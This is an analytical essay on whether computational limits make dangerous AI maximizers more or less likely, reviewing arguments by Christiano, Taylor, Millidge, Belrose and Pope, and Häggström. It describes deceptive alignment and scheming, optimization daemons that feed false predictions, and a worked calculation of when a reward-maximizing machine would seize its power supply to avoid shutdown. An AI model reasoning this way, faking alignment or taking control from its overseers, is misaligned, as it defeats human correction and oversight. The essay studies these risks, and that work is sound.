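Computational limits would make AI more dangerous if they ruled out good goals more readily than bad ones. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano writes that most plausible failures of orthogonality are "bad news, perhaps very bad news". If powerful agents cannot pursue some goals efficiently, he thinks those goals are much more likely to include human values than making paperclips. The most successful agents might then be those that want only to expand their own influence. Christiano is less sure of the orthogonality thesis than Yudkowsky is, but suspects he may be more pessimistic about controlling AI.

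This claim is about likelihood, so it doesn't conflict with the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligence that protects human welfare could be possible but rare, because most machines that started with this goal would lose it or be outcompeted by rivals.

### Compressing goals along with beliefs

One argument for expecting simple goals starts from the idea that intelligence is largely compression. An astronomer who knows Newton's laws can replace a thick book of planetary positions with a few equations and a note of where the planets are today. More intelligent agents find more patterns, so they can represent the same facts in less space. An agent also has to represent its goals, and if it compresses them in the same way, they should become simpler as it becomes more intelligent.

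People who make this argument expect the simplest goals to be maximizing ones. An agent can count the copies of some tiny molecular pattern in a world by examining each small region separately and adding up the results. Scoring a world by how just its laws are is more complex, because the agent has to consider how millions of people affect one another. Limiting a goal's scope also adds complexity. An agent that wants the pattern only in one room, for example, needs to know whether the doorway and the space inside the walls count as part of the room. Proponents therefore predict a machine that tries to fill the universe with a microscopic pattern that no one else cares about.

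Strict hedonic utilitarians are a partial human precedent. Most people value honesty, friendship, dignity and much else, but these utilitarians value only pleasure for its own sake. A few say the best possible universe would be full of matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Their example shows that a mind can greatly simplify its values by reflecting on them. But few philosophers hold this view, and even they tend to look after their friends, so the example doesn't show that minds usually simplify their values this way.

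Developers would presumably try to stop such a change during training. But an AI that understood it was in training might behave well just to stop people from changing its goal, which is known as deceptive alignment. It would behave in much the same way whatever its goal was, so rewarding good behaviour would do little to protect a complicated goal. If the training method also favoured simpler networks, it could gradually simplify the goal without visibly changing the AI's behaviour.

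The weak point in the argument is the step from a simpler description to a simpler goal. Suppose an AI wants to collect certain numbers and stores them as a list of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000. When it learns what an even number is, it can replace the 500 entries with one short rule. The description is now much shorter, but the AI still wants the same numbers. Turning a concern for human welfare into a desire for molecular patterns would instead require compression that discards most of what the agent wants. An agent that judges changes by its present goal would refuse this for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

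If an astronomer's model is too simple, the planets won't appear where it predicts. No observation could show in the same way that an agent had oversimplified its goal, so nothing outside the agent would correct the mistake. But a complicated goal doesn't make an agent's predictions worse, so the main reason for compressing beliefs doesn't apply to goals.

An agent might also simplify its goals for other reasons. An agent with many conflicting goals will waste effort unless it has a way to settle the conflicts, and a single principle would settle them all. A powerful agent will also run into cases that its old categories don't cover. Adding an exception for each one would produce a long list that is hard to apply consistently.

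An agent can also simplify its goal when its ontology changes. Suppose someone who thinks the Earth is flat wants to reach its edge, and then learns that it is round. To keep exactly the same goal, they would have to maintain a detailed picture of a flat Earth alongside the true one. It would be much easier to decide that they now want to go to the South Pole, or into space. When the old goal doesn't determine how to translate it into the new ontology, as often happens in de Blanc's method, a preference for simplicity could determine which translation the agent adopts. Over many changes of theory, the agent's goal could become very different from the original.

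However, it isn't clear that a capable agent would gain much by having simple goals. A one-megabyte goal takes up only a millionth of a terabyte, so shrinking it would free almost no memory. Heavy compression can also make knowledge slower to use. Physicists could in principle derive all of chemistry from particle physics, but chemists still keep tables of boiling points because looking one up takes seconds. A superintelligence would save time in the same way, so when it learned a deeper theory, it would often keep the detailed facts alongside it and end up storing more.

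More intelligent animals don't seem to have simpler goals than less intelligent ones. Dogs care about more things than single-celled organisms do, and people care about more than dogs do. An intelligent mind can represent things that a simpler mind can't, which gives it more things to want. Pressure toward simplicity may affect how an agent resolves conflicts and translates old concepts, but the argument that it reduces the agent's goals to a single microscopic pattern is speculative.

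### Discarding parts that seldom matter

Bostrom describes a more limited way in which an agent could simplify its own goal. Storing and processing each part of a utility function has a cost. If that cost is large compared with the chance that the part will ever make a difference, the agent has an instrumental reason to delete it. The agent would also have to consider how big the difference might be, so it would delete a part when

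cost of keeping it > chance that it matters × difference it would make

Suppose a machine wants paperclips but also has a rule against mining Mars, and would consider breaking the rule as bad as losing a million paperclips. It sees a one-in-a-billion chance that it will ever be able to mine Mars, so the rule is worth a thousandth of a paperclip to it. If the machine could use the memory that stores the rule to make a hundredth of a paperclip, it would delete the rule. If it later reached Mars, it would then have no reason not to mine it.

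This could be a problem for rules about how an agent should use great power, because a weak agent would rarely apply them. But a machine that expected to become powerful would value them more. If it thought the chance of reaching Mars was one in a million, the rule would be worth a whole paperclip, so the machine would keep it. It could also move the rule to backup storage that uses few resources and look it up if it ever approached Mars.

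The test doesn't favour simple goals as such. A machine that dealt with people every day would keep a long, intricate rule about how to treat them, but it might drop a very short rule that never came up. The machine also applies the test using its existing goal, so it wouldn't knowingly delete anything it expected to matter much.

### The running cost of a complicated goal

Christiano suggests on Arbital that powerful agents could have trouble controlling their own internal processes. He imagines an agent made up of many varied processes, some of which are good at getting themselves copied but don't help with the agent's overall goal. Stopping these from spreading would take constant effort, much as a large company has to stop its departments from pursuing bigger budgets at the expense of its profits. An agent that wanted only to reproduce and gain influence might need less effort, because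 it could let its character change in whatever way competition favoured.

Christiano adds that an agent might need to control its internal processes to do anything competently. In that case, influence-seekers would need this control too. For example, a company whose departments constantly fight one another doesn't gain much influence, even if influence is all its owners want. Influence-seekers would then have an advantage only to the extent that a more specific goal requires extra control.

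Christiano's 48% figure, for a project that a complicated goal makes 5% less productive, assumes that productivity is log-normal. This means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and here one standard deviation multiplies or divides productivity by 2. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore ln 2, or about 0.693. If the two projects vary independently, the difference between their logarithms has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.693, or about 0.980. The handicap shifts the average difference by ln 0.95, or about −0.051. This gives

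P(slower project wins) = Φ(−0.051 / 0.980) ≈ Φ(−0.052) ≈ 0.48

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. Luck varies so much more than the handicap that the race is nearly even.

The odds are much worse for bigger handicaps. A project half as productive as its rival has about a 24% chance of winning, and one a tenth as productive has about a 1% chance. Christiano worries that people who estimate a method to be 10% as effective as another may be badly wrong, and that the true figure could be 0.0001%. In this model, a project with that handicap would have practically no chance.

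Small handicaps also matter more over many rounds, because luck tends to even out. Suppose that instead of running a single race, the projects compete in repeated rounds. In each round, a project's resources grow by a newly drawn factor, and the slower project's typical factor is always 5% lower.

| Number of rounds | Chance that the slower project is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 5% |

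This helps explain a disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky about what the orthogonality thesis requires. Yudkowsky suggested counting it as true if a paperclip maximizer could think 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources and about the same level of technology. Christiano had assumed that the maximizer's relative efficiency would have to approach 100% as agents became more sophisticated. A permanent 5% gap would pass Yudkowsky's test but could still eliminate the maximizer in a long enough competition. Even if the thesis required only 50% efficiency, Christiano thought 99% confidence in it was much too high, though he would have called it "very likely".

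Given his other views, Christiano guesses that a 5% gap might mean a loss of tenths of a percent for people who want AI to serve human values. He calls this regrettable but far from catastrophic. Coordination could reduce the loss further, because the gap matters only if there is a race.

### Goals about the agent's own inputs

Christiano suggests that powerful agents might be able to keep only sensory goals stable, which would rule out both paperclip maximizers and machines that care about people. On Arbital, he also mentions a less extreme possibility, in which some useful algorithms may be built around optimizing an agent's inputs. Redirecting them toward the outside world might always use up a fixed fraction of the agent's resources. Agents with goals about the outside world would then be possible but permanently handicapped.

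A machine that cares only about its reward signal might not leave people alone even after setting the signal to its maximum, depending on what it expects them to do. Suppose people already give a machine the maximum reward of 1 at every step, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance after each step that they will switch it off for good. The machine could cut this risk to one in a million by taking control of its power supply and reward signal, but if the attempt failed, people would switch it off at once and it would get no further reward.

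| Discount factor per step | Expected reward with people in control | Expected reward after taking control | Chance of success needed to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 10.0 | More than 99% |
| 0.99 | 91 | 100 | More than 91% |
| 0.9999 | 909 | 9,901 | More than 9% |

The expected reward in each case is 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)), where γ is the discount factor and p is the risk of being switched off after each step. A machine with a low γ gives little weight to later rewards, so it has almost nothing to gain from taking control. If γ is close to 1, the machine would accept a large risk of failure in trying to take control, even though people were already giving it full reward at every step.

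After taking control, the patient machine would still have some use for more resources. If better defences cut the risk from one in a million to one in a billion, its expected reward would rise from 9,901 to about 10,000. The gains shrink quickly, as they do for Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, so even a small downside to acquiring more could make the machine stop. A paperclip maximizer has no such ceiling, because twice as much steel can make twice as many paperclips. The patient machine might therefore use far less of the universe, but people would already have lost control by the time this difference mattered.

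The calculation's assumptions needn't hold for every sensory goal. It assumes that the machine cares about future inputs and places no value on having none. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 and being switched off counted as 0, the machine could never do better than being switched off, and it would prefer that if it expected even one penalty. A machine whose goal didn't involve reward might have less to protect. One that wanted a black camera image could cover the lens, and whether it then resisted being switched off would depend on how it scored having no image.

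Training a machine with rewards also wouldn't necessarily make it want reward. The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* points out that people don't try to maximize what evolution selected for. They use birth control, build monasteries and care about abstract mathematics. Reward shapes what a machine learns in a similar way, so the machine could end up wanting something else that was associated with reward during training.

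This objection applies to the claim that trained machines will be reward maximizers. It doesn't address what a reward maximizer would do. Even if Christiano is right that only sensory goals last, drift could lead to many different sensory goals. The dangerous case is a patient reward maximizer with something to fear from people, and nobody has shown that drift would usually produce one.

### Selection for intelligence itself

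Competition could also favour agents that want intelligence for its own sake, rather than paperclips or human welfare. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that when agents improve themselves and compete with one another, those that last will increasingly have this goal. The paper accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality.

The essay takes this idea from the philosopher Nick Land. Bostrom and Omohundro treat survival, resources and greater intelligence as means to an agent's other goals. Land thinks that selection turns these means into ends. For example, animals evolved a desire for food because eating helped them reproduce, and they now want food whether or not they will ever have offspring. Land expects intelligence to become an end in the same way, and to prevail over other goals because it helps an agent get everything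 else. Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis holds that values and beliefs are too entangled to vary separately. Land's claim is stronger because he also predicts the direction in which values will move.

According to the essay, a paperclip maximizer would have extra work to do in such a competition. It would have to keep its concept of a paperclip usable through every change in its understanding of physics. It would also have to go on wanting paperclips after learning that this desire was an accident of training, and turn down changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that wanted only greater capability could put all this effort into gaining it.

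Yudkowsky's main answer to such arguments is that a competent maximizer does science whenever science leads to more paperclips, and can put off making paperclips as long as growing first would yield more of them. The essay concedes that an agent can pursue curiosity or resources without valuing them for their own sake, but replies that the burden of maintaining the goal could still affect which agents win.

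How much this overhead matters depends on whether it grows with the agent. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and an intelligence-seeker start with equal resources, and both would double them every year if they had no overheads. If keeping its goal uses up 1% of the maximizer's resources each year, it will have about 47% of the combined total after ten years and 27% after a hundred. If growth could continue for a thousand years, its share would fall to about 0.004%. But if the maximizer starts with 100 units and its overhead is always 1 unit a year, the gap levels off at about 2% of its rival's resources.

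An agent with twice as many computers doesn't need twice as many definitions of a paperclip, so the work of storing and updating that concept seems closer to fixed. Checking that every new factory and copy of the agent still serves the goal seems to take work that grows more nearly in proportion to their number. An intelligence-seeker would also have to check its copies if it didn't want them to turn against it. The essay doesn't estimate how large the difference would be.

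Selection also takes time. Nothing can double its resources every year for a thousand years, because it would run out of atoms long before then. If one agent gained control of everything in ten years, its goal might depend much more on how people had trained it than on which goals do best in the long run. People and other agents could also interfere with selection, as farmers do when they breed animals that would soon die in the wild.

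The essay grants that an agent could win early and lock in its goal, and calls this "the real crux". It argues that an agent with no rivals would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict, all of which require intelligence. This seems right, but it shows only that the agent would need to be intelligent. A paperclip maximizer could do all these things for the sake of paperclips, and with no competitors left, a small inefficiency wouldn't eliminate it.

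The essay also argues that a machine reflective enough to defeat everyone else would probably notice that its goal was left over from training. But the machine could notice this and keep the goal anyway. Parents can learn that evolution gave them their love for their children and still love them just as much.

Human history gives the essay some support. An alien who saw the Large Hadron Collider wouldn't guess that its builders had evolved to find food and mates, so intelligence can take desires far from their origins. But the old desires often remain. Students who learn quantum mechanics don't usually lose interest in sex or change their taste in art. People seem to have added new goals more than they have replaced old ones, and few want intelligence above everything else.

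Competition doesn't always reward intelligence. One reader points out in the comments that ants are enormously successful because they suit their surroundings. If software agents could copy themselves using almost no resources and adopt one another's useful tricks, vast numbers of simple, quickly changing agents might outcompete a few highly intelligent ones. The reply is that ants aren't competing with people for control of the world, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That may be true of ants, but it may not hold for agents that evolve much faster.

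The essay lists several findings that would count against its argument, including that models keep to their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, and that in complex environments, agents with narrow, rigid goals regularly beat agents that optimize for intelligence. People could test these claims, at least on a small scale, which is an advantage over arguments about the space of all possible minds.

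Even if the essay is right, the agent that wins would still have a resource-acquiring goal. Greater intelligence takes computers, and computers take energy and materials that people also use. Two agents seeking greater intelligence could also fight over these resources if they disagreed about what counts as greater intelligence, for example if one wanted to prove more theorems and the other to make better predictions. The essay allows that a real superintelligence might be completely indifferent to whether people survive. It disagrees with the paperclip story partly about what would come afterwards. It holds that a universe of ever more capable minds might contain understanding and beauty even with no people in it, whereas a universe of paperclips would contain neither.

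## The claim that limits make dangerous maximizers less likely

Many critics of the orthogonality thesis accept that a paperclip maximizer is possible but doubt that one is likely to arise. Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis (2024) is the most developed version of this view. Taylor thinks greater intelligence changes agents' goals without making them all the same. She rejects both strong orthogonality and what she calls diagonality, the idea that all agents' final goals converge to a single point as they become more intelligent.

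Taylor doubts that real agents divide as neatly as people often picture into beliefs that improve with thinking and values that stay fixed. She expects much of an agent to change as it thinks, with the result depending on where it started. Her very rough guess is that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, which is close to diagonality, though she says it isn't clear what the number measures. One commenter guessed 60 degrees.

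Taylor's main argument starts from the premise that agents of ordinary intelligence have too little computing power to be ideal maximizers, so they need values in a form they can handle. An animal that can't do mathematics won't value an elegant proof, and one whose brain is too simple for social life probably won't have social values. For very intelligent agents, she relies on the argument that money pumps push preferences toward coherence.

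If she is right, an agent's goals depend on its intelligence. But making paperclips is a simple, coherent goal, so the argument gives no reason to expect fewer maximizers among very capable machines.

### Trading beliefs for values

Taylor also argues that beliefs and values are interchangeable to some extent, so if intelligence affects one, it probably affects the other. Suppose an agent thinks two possible worlds are equally likely. Action a is worth 4 in world 1 and 1 in world 2, while action b is worth 2 in world 1 and 4 in world 2. Now suppose we describe the agent differently, raising the probability of world 1 to 2/3 and halving every utility there.

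| Description | Probabilities of worlds 1 and 2 | Utilities of a | Utilities of b | Expected value of a | Expected value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 and 1/2 | 4 and 1 | 2 and 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Altered | 2/3 and 1/3 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 4 | 5/3 | 2 |

The agent chooses b in both cases. Both expected values have shrunk by a third, which doesn't affect their order. The same trick works for any number of worlds. Multiply the probability of each world w by some positive number k(w), rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and divide the utilities in that world by k(w):

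P′(w) = k(w) · P(w) / Z  and  U′(o, w) = U(o) / k(w)

Z is the sum of k(w) · P(w) over all worlds. The k's cancel, leaving every action's expected value divided by the same Z. In the example, k is 2 in world 1 and 1 in world 2, and Z is 1.5.

The new utility has to depend on the world as well as the outcome. Suppose the original utility is the number of paperclips made. Action a makes 4 paperclips in world 1, and action b makes 4 in world 2. The original agent values these results equally, but the altered agent values the first at 2 and the second at 4. The altered agent isn't strictly a paperclip maximizer, because it values paperclips more in world 2.

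Someone who knew that the agent cared only about the number of paperclips could rule out the altered description, but they couldn't learn this by watching it choose. If they offered it a choice between 10 paperclips in world 1 and 10 in world 2, the original agent would assign each bet an expected utility of 5 and the altered one would assign each 10/3, so both would be indifferent.

The algebra shows that behaviour doesn't reveal how an agent divides into beliefs and values, but it doesn't show that there is no division. A bill for 12 euros could be for six apples at 2 euros each or four at 3, and although the total doesn't reveal which, there was still a price and a number of apples. Similarly, a machine could store its probabilities in one file and its utilities in another, and an engineer could read both. A brain or a neural network may have no such files, but that would depend on how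 the mind works, which the algebra doesn't establish. Taylor herself considers this argument weaker than the one from limited computation.

The duality has no effect on how dangerous an agent is. If action b is seizing a steelworks, the owners lose it under either description.

### Values that change with thinking

Taylor models an agent that thinks with limited resources using logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. A growing number of programs bet on the statements, a theorem prover gradually settles the bets, and the market prices serve as probabilities. For example, the price of "the trillionth digit of pi is 7" might stay near 10% until the prover calculates the digit.

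Some statements are undecidable, meaning that the rules of the system neither prove nor disprove them, so the prover never settles them. Their prices still converge, but two markets that began differently can converge on different prices. Taylor takes this as evidence against diagonality, since unlimited thinking wouldn't bring the two into agreement. But the prices keep changing before they converge, because traders keep finding connections between statements and it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable. If an agent's judgments of value were prices in such a market, they would change as the agent thought, without converging on a universal answer.

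How much the agent's goals would change as it thinks depends on how precisely it defines value. If "value" is an undefined word in the market, connected to other statements only by a few examples, thinking could change much of what the agent wants. If value is defined as the number of paperclips, a proof that a plan will make 12 paperclips fixes the plan's value at 12. Further thinking could correct a mistaken estimate, but it wouldn't change the definition. The agent would still have to define "paperclip", which brings back the problem of ontology change. Even so, a goal like justice is at much greater risk of changing under logical induction than a goal like counting.

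The limits on orthogonality seem especially likely to rule out human values. Taylor argues that the human brain has no separate value component that language and reflection don't affect. Thinking about morality can change both what people say they value and how they act. If some part of human values does stay fixed, she expects it to be about things that mattered to our ancestors, such as food and social acceptance, and not to apply clearly to the universe that physics describes. She concludes that a superintelligence probably can't share the values people have now.

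Her view is therefore not especially reassuring. She thinks something like a paperclip maximizer is probably possible, and she doesn't claim that superintelligences would be good. These arguments mostly imply that human values are harder to preserve. They imply that a maximizer is less likely only if its goal is vague enough to change as the system thinks about it.

Taylor also argues that a machine could be taken over from within. Suppose a machine searches through a vast number of programs for one that predicts well, and finds one that is itself an agent with goals. This program might predict accurately until the machine relied on it, then give false predictions that served its own goals. Researchers call such a program an optimization daemon. Taylor thinks simple designs with separate beliefs and values tend to produce daemons when they get enough computing power.

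One commenter is confident that designers could build a kind of immune system against daemons. If they couldn't, a machine would be less likely to keep the goal it was built for, whether that was making paperclips or protecting people. A daemon that took over would have done so because it was good at gaining control, so the result might resemble the influence-seeking agents that Christiano fears. The takeover would change which dangerous goal to expect more than it would reduce the danger.

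### The cost of accepting any goal

Machine learning offers more practical evidence that minds don't divide neatly into goals and intelligence. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge distinguishes the claim that people can design a machine for any goal from the claim that a single machine can switch between arbitrary goals while running. He disputes only that machines will normally be able to switch.

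A machine that can switch goals has three separate components. A world model predicts the results of possible actions, a reward function scores those results, and a planner searches for the action with the best score. Many systems work differently. In model-free reinforcement learning, training produces a network that maps a situation directly to an action, or to an estimate of future reward, without first predicting the results of each action. The network learns behavior that suits one reward function and may be useless for another.

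Engineers accept this inflexibility because habits take little computation to use. Suppose a planner has three options at each step and looks ten steps ahead. It has to consider 3^10 = 59,049 sequences for every decision, while a trained network needs only one pass. If training takes as much computation as considering 10 million sequences, and a pass takes about as much as considering one, the network will have used less computation in total after 170 decisions. A machine should therefore rely on habit if it will make millions of decisions for the same goal, and plan if it gets a new goal every hundred decisions.

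Being ready for any goal also means remembering things that don't matter for the present one. A warehouse robot that only has to put boxes on the right shelves can ignore their colours. If its owner later wants the boxes sorted by colour, it will lack the information. A robot prepared for every possible request would have to remember everything about every box.

Millidge therefore sees complete separation as one end of a range, and expects different machines to fall at different points along it. A single very general system might dominate if generality requires few resources, but there might be huge numbers of specialized systems if it requires many.

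This is a good objection to picturing an AI as a universal planner with a slot for its goal. But a paperclip maximizer never has to change its final goal, so it doesn't need the slot. It could be a set of paperclip-making habits, like the program that Armstrong's imaginary super-agent might design.

A machine that relied entirely on habits would probably struggle to take over the world, though. Habits work best in familiar situations, and a machine couldn't practise on thousands of real takeovers. If people cut off its electricity, it would have to pursue a new goal, such as getting control of a power station. It would need a planner that accepts many instrumental goals, even if its final goal never changed, so it would face much of the computational burden that Millidge describes.

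His argument therefore lowers the probability of dangerous maximizers, especially in industries where specialized machines can do the work, but it doesn't rule them out. Companies will pay for general planning when their problems keep changing, and even a few of those planners with bad goals would endanger people.

### Counting arguments

If a trained machine has no slot for a goal, it is misleading to picture training as drawing a goal from a list. Some arguments for AI risk seem to rely on this picture. Carlsmith considers whether training might produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other goal later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, whereas an honest AI needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. In this sense there are "more" schemers, so it seems we should expect training to produce one.

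Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. With 19,999 possible answers to each pair, the number of functions that give the right answers for those 992 has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these functions get most other sums wrong. By the counting argument, the network should have memorized the 992 answers and failed on other sums, but it learned something that also worked on new pairs.

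Training could reach the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that got nearly everything right on the training data but did no better than chance on new data. The internal numbers of these networks were often similar to those of the good ones. Ordinary training still produced good networks instead, with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no known reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one describes the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. Choosing the line's two ends at random gives 1/3. Choosing a random point along a radius and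 drawing the line through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2, and choosing the line's midpoint at random from the disc gives 1/4. The question has no answer until someone specifies how to choose the line. Similarly, the share of goals that are dangerous doesn't determine how likely training is to produce a dangerous one.

One good reply comes from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, who argues that one should count programs or network settings instead of the functions they compute. Suppose a program has 100 bits. If a rule for addition needs only 20 of them, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs contain the rule. If a table of memorized answers needs 90 bits, only 2^10 programs contain any particular table. Even with a billion different tables, programs with the rule would outnumber programs with a table by about a trillion to one. This kind of count correctly predicts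 that the network will learn to add.

A bias toward short programs might also favor schemers. A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay points out that it takes extra bits to specify that a goal must be helpfulness. A program that takes its goal from whatever is in its memory could be shorter, and almost anything there could serve as the goal. If the program were clever enough to scheme, it would behave well in training whatever its goal was, so training wouldn't remove it.

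The same commenter grants that limits on computing speed disfavor schemers, because a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. These limits therefore make dangerous maximizers less likely, at least those that would have to hide. The size of the effect is unknown, and the commenter thinks it might be tiny. The extra work could be a small handicap for a machine that already plans far ahead.

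Defenders of a looser version of Carlsmith's argument also deny that success at generalizing refutes it. Suppose a stranger spent Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, one Indian restaurant, and far more cinemas than golf courses. It would be reasonable to guess that they ate Chinese food. Learning that they played golf would show that counting the options had failed to predict one of their choices, but it would reveal little about what they like to eat. Similarly, training might strongly favour correct sums without favouring honest goals.

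Another commenter under the essay offers evidence about goals, citing an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) with an AI trained to play a video game. In its training levels, a coin was always at the far right, and the AI learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem, although countless strange goals would still have fitted the training. This is encouraging because it shows that training can favour the intended goal over a vast number of alternatives when the AI isn't acting to protect a different one, which this AI was much too simple to do.

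*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a middle position, accepting that a count provides some evidence but arguing that it should carry less weight the further it is from how training really works. In the comments, its author applies the counting argument to biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a minute fraction would produce something with legs. Evolution still gave mice legs because it doesn't draw at random. Nobody knows how hard it is to create a training process that favours harmless machines as reliably as evolution favoured legs.

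Besides rejecting the count, Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, partly because they think neural networks are poorly suited to it. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of reasoning. Training also favours functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. These considerations are reasonable, but 0.1% seems overconfident. A model that writes out its reasoning can follow a long chain even if each pass through the network is shallow.

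They also doubt that a score inside a machine would become a goal about the world. For example, a hospital system might generate many plans for an operation, use a classifier to estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and pick the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one that tells the staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate. That plan would exploit a flaw in the classifier, but the system would have no reason to blackmail the hospital's managers to stop them from scheduling surgery. This makes one route to a dangerous maximizer less likely, though a system that generated its plans by modelling the whole hospital might be harder to predict.

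Belrose and Pope think "goal" is just a convenient description of a pattern of behaviour, and that the best way to predict an AI's goals is to look at the behaviour it learned from. This method can predict danger as well as safety. If a company trains an AI on examples of ruthless profit-making, we should expect it to make profits ruthlessly. It would have a resource-acquiring goal without any scheming, because its makers would have trained it to have one.

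### Possibility and probability

Counting arguments are one way to slide from what is possible to what is likely, as *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses defenders of doing. The essay separates three claims:

- It is possible in theory to combine high intelligence with almost any goal.
- There is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly.
- Intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so AI is nearly certain to be unfriendly.

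Bostrom and Armstrong argue for the possibility. The essay accepts that a substantial chance is plausible, but says this claim needs its own evidence. It attributes part of the confusion to the word "orthogonal", which many people read as "uncorrelated". In its author's informal poll, 14 of 16 people answered that the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. Some of them may have meant only that neither logically implies the other. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These samples are too small to show how common the confusion is.

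The essay also suggests why intelligence and good goals might go together in practice. Nearly all developers want AI that won't kill everyone, and if making it safe is about as easy as making it dangerous, most of them will succeed. The easiest way to build a mind might be to copy a brain or imitate evolution, which could bring familiar motives with it. Or a machine might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some sense of social responsibility. The essay doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are.

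Critics are right to object when someone treats a proof that an intelligent system can lack good goals as evidence that it probably will. This objection doesn't make dangerous maximizers less probable, but it means that their probability has to be shown in some other way. Critics would make the opposite mistake if they rejected a bad argument for danger and concluded that the danger is small.

### Would a general intelligence question its goal?

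Another objection would rule out paperclip maximizers altogether if it succeeded. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) argue that the standard case for catastrophic risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control requires general intelligence, which covers everything that people can think about, while the orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, Bostrom's narrow sense of the word. If the two premises use different senses, the conclusion that AI poses a catastrophic risk doesn't follow from them.

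Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine that wants to win at Go. People who worry about AI expect it to realize that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing everyone might improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realize that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. They argue that a machine that surpasses people in every field should surpass them at ethics too, and that it seems arbitrary to suppose it would never question its goal.

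Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that being able to consider an idea is different from accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "breaking the Ten Commandments", the machine could agree that killing everyone is bad and still not care.

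Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and sometimes might, but he expects it to keep the goal for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. He sees no need for two kinds of intelligence, because all the machine's reasoning, including about ethics, would serve the goal it already has.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-making machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if the machine switched for that reason, its final goal must have been something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal comes along", not just to make paperclips. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a mind can have the kind of stable final goal in dispute.

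Häggström thinks Müller and Cannon's hope can come true only if three contested philosophical claims all hold: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them would make the agent act on them. He is sceptical but doesn't rule this out. If all three claims are true, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would almost certainly abandon its goal.

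That would make this the only one of these arguments to exclude the standard example completely, though because of facts about morality, not computational limits. People might still be in danger. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that hedonistic utilitarianism is the moral truth. A superintelligence that acted on it would have the maximizing, resource-acquiring goal of rearranging as much matter as possible to produce pleasure. Human brains are far from the best arrangement for this, so the superintelligence would have a moral reason to replace them.

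At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström also considers a case between every mind ending up with the same goal and every goal being stable. Several goals would be stable, and each would attract the goals near it. An AI that started near a good one would drift toward it and stay. Designers would have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies, but they might not need to specify human values exactly.

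### Whether human goals are the fragile ones

Several of these arguments would be bad news if they affected humane goals more than simple ones, as Christiano expects. The more parts a goal has, the more likely limits are to damage at least one of them. Suppose each part has a 99% chance of surviving a major change in how an agent thinks, independently of the others. A goal with a hundred parts then has only about a 37% chance of surviving intact.

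This calculation is probably too pessimistic about human values. The parts of human morality support one another, and someone who lost one idea about fairness might be able to reconstruct it from the rest. An AI could also lose a small part without much harm. But losing a crucial part could be disastrous, for example if it still wanted people to be happy but no longer cared whether they agreed to what it did to them.

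Critics of AI risk can answer that human goals needn't be hard to add to a machine that learns from people. To predict what people write, a model must learn a lot about what they want, fear and consider fair, so a goal can be built from concepts the model already has. A commenter under Millidge's essay suggests that models trained on broad human data are good at pursuing any goal a person might plausibly have, and guesses that some of this flexibility survives later training with rewards. If that is right, human data could make a humane goal about as easy to add as a simple one, and much easier to add than a goal no human has thought of.

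*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a related complaint, that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on an analogy with evolution instead of a testable theory when they argue that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours. The complaint is fair, but their prediction could still be true even if they lack good evidence for it.

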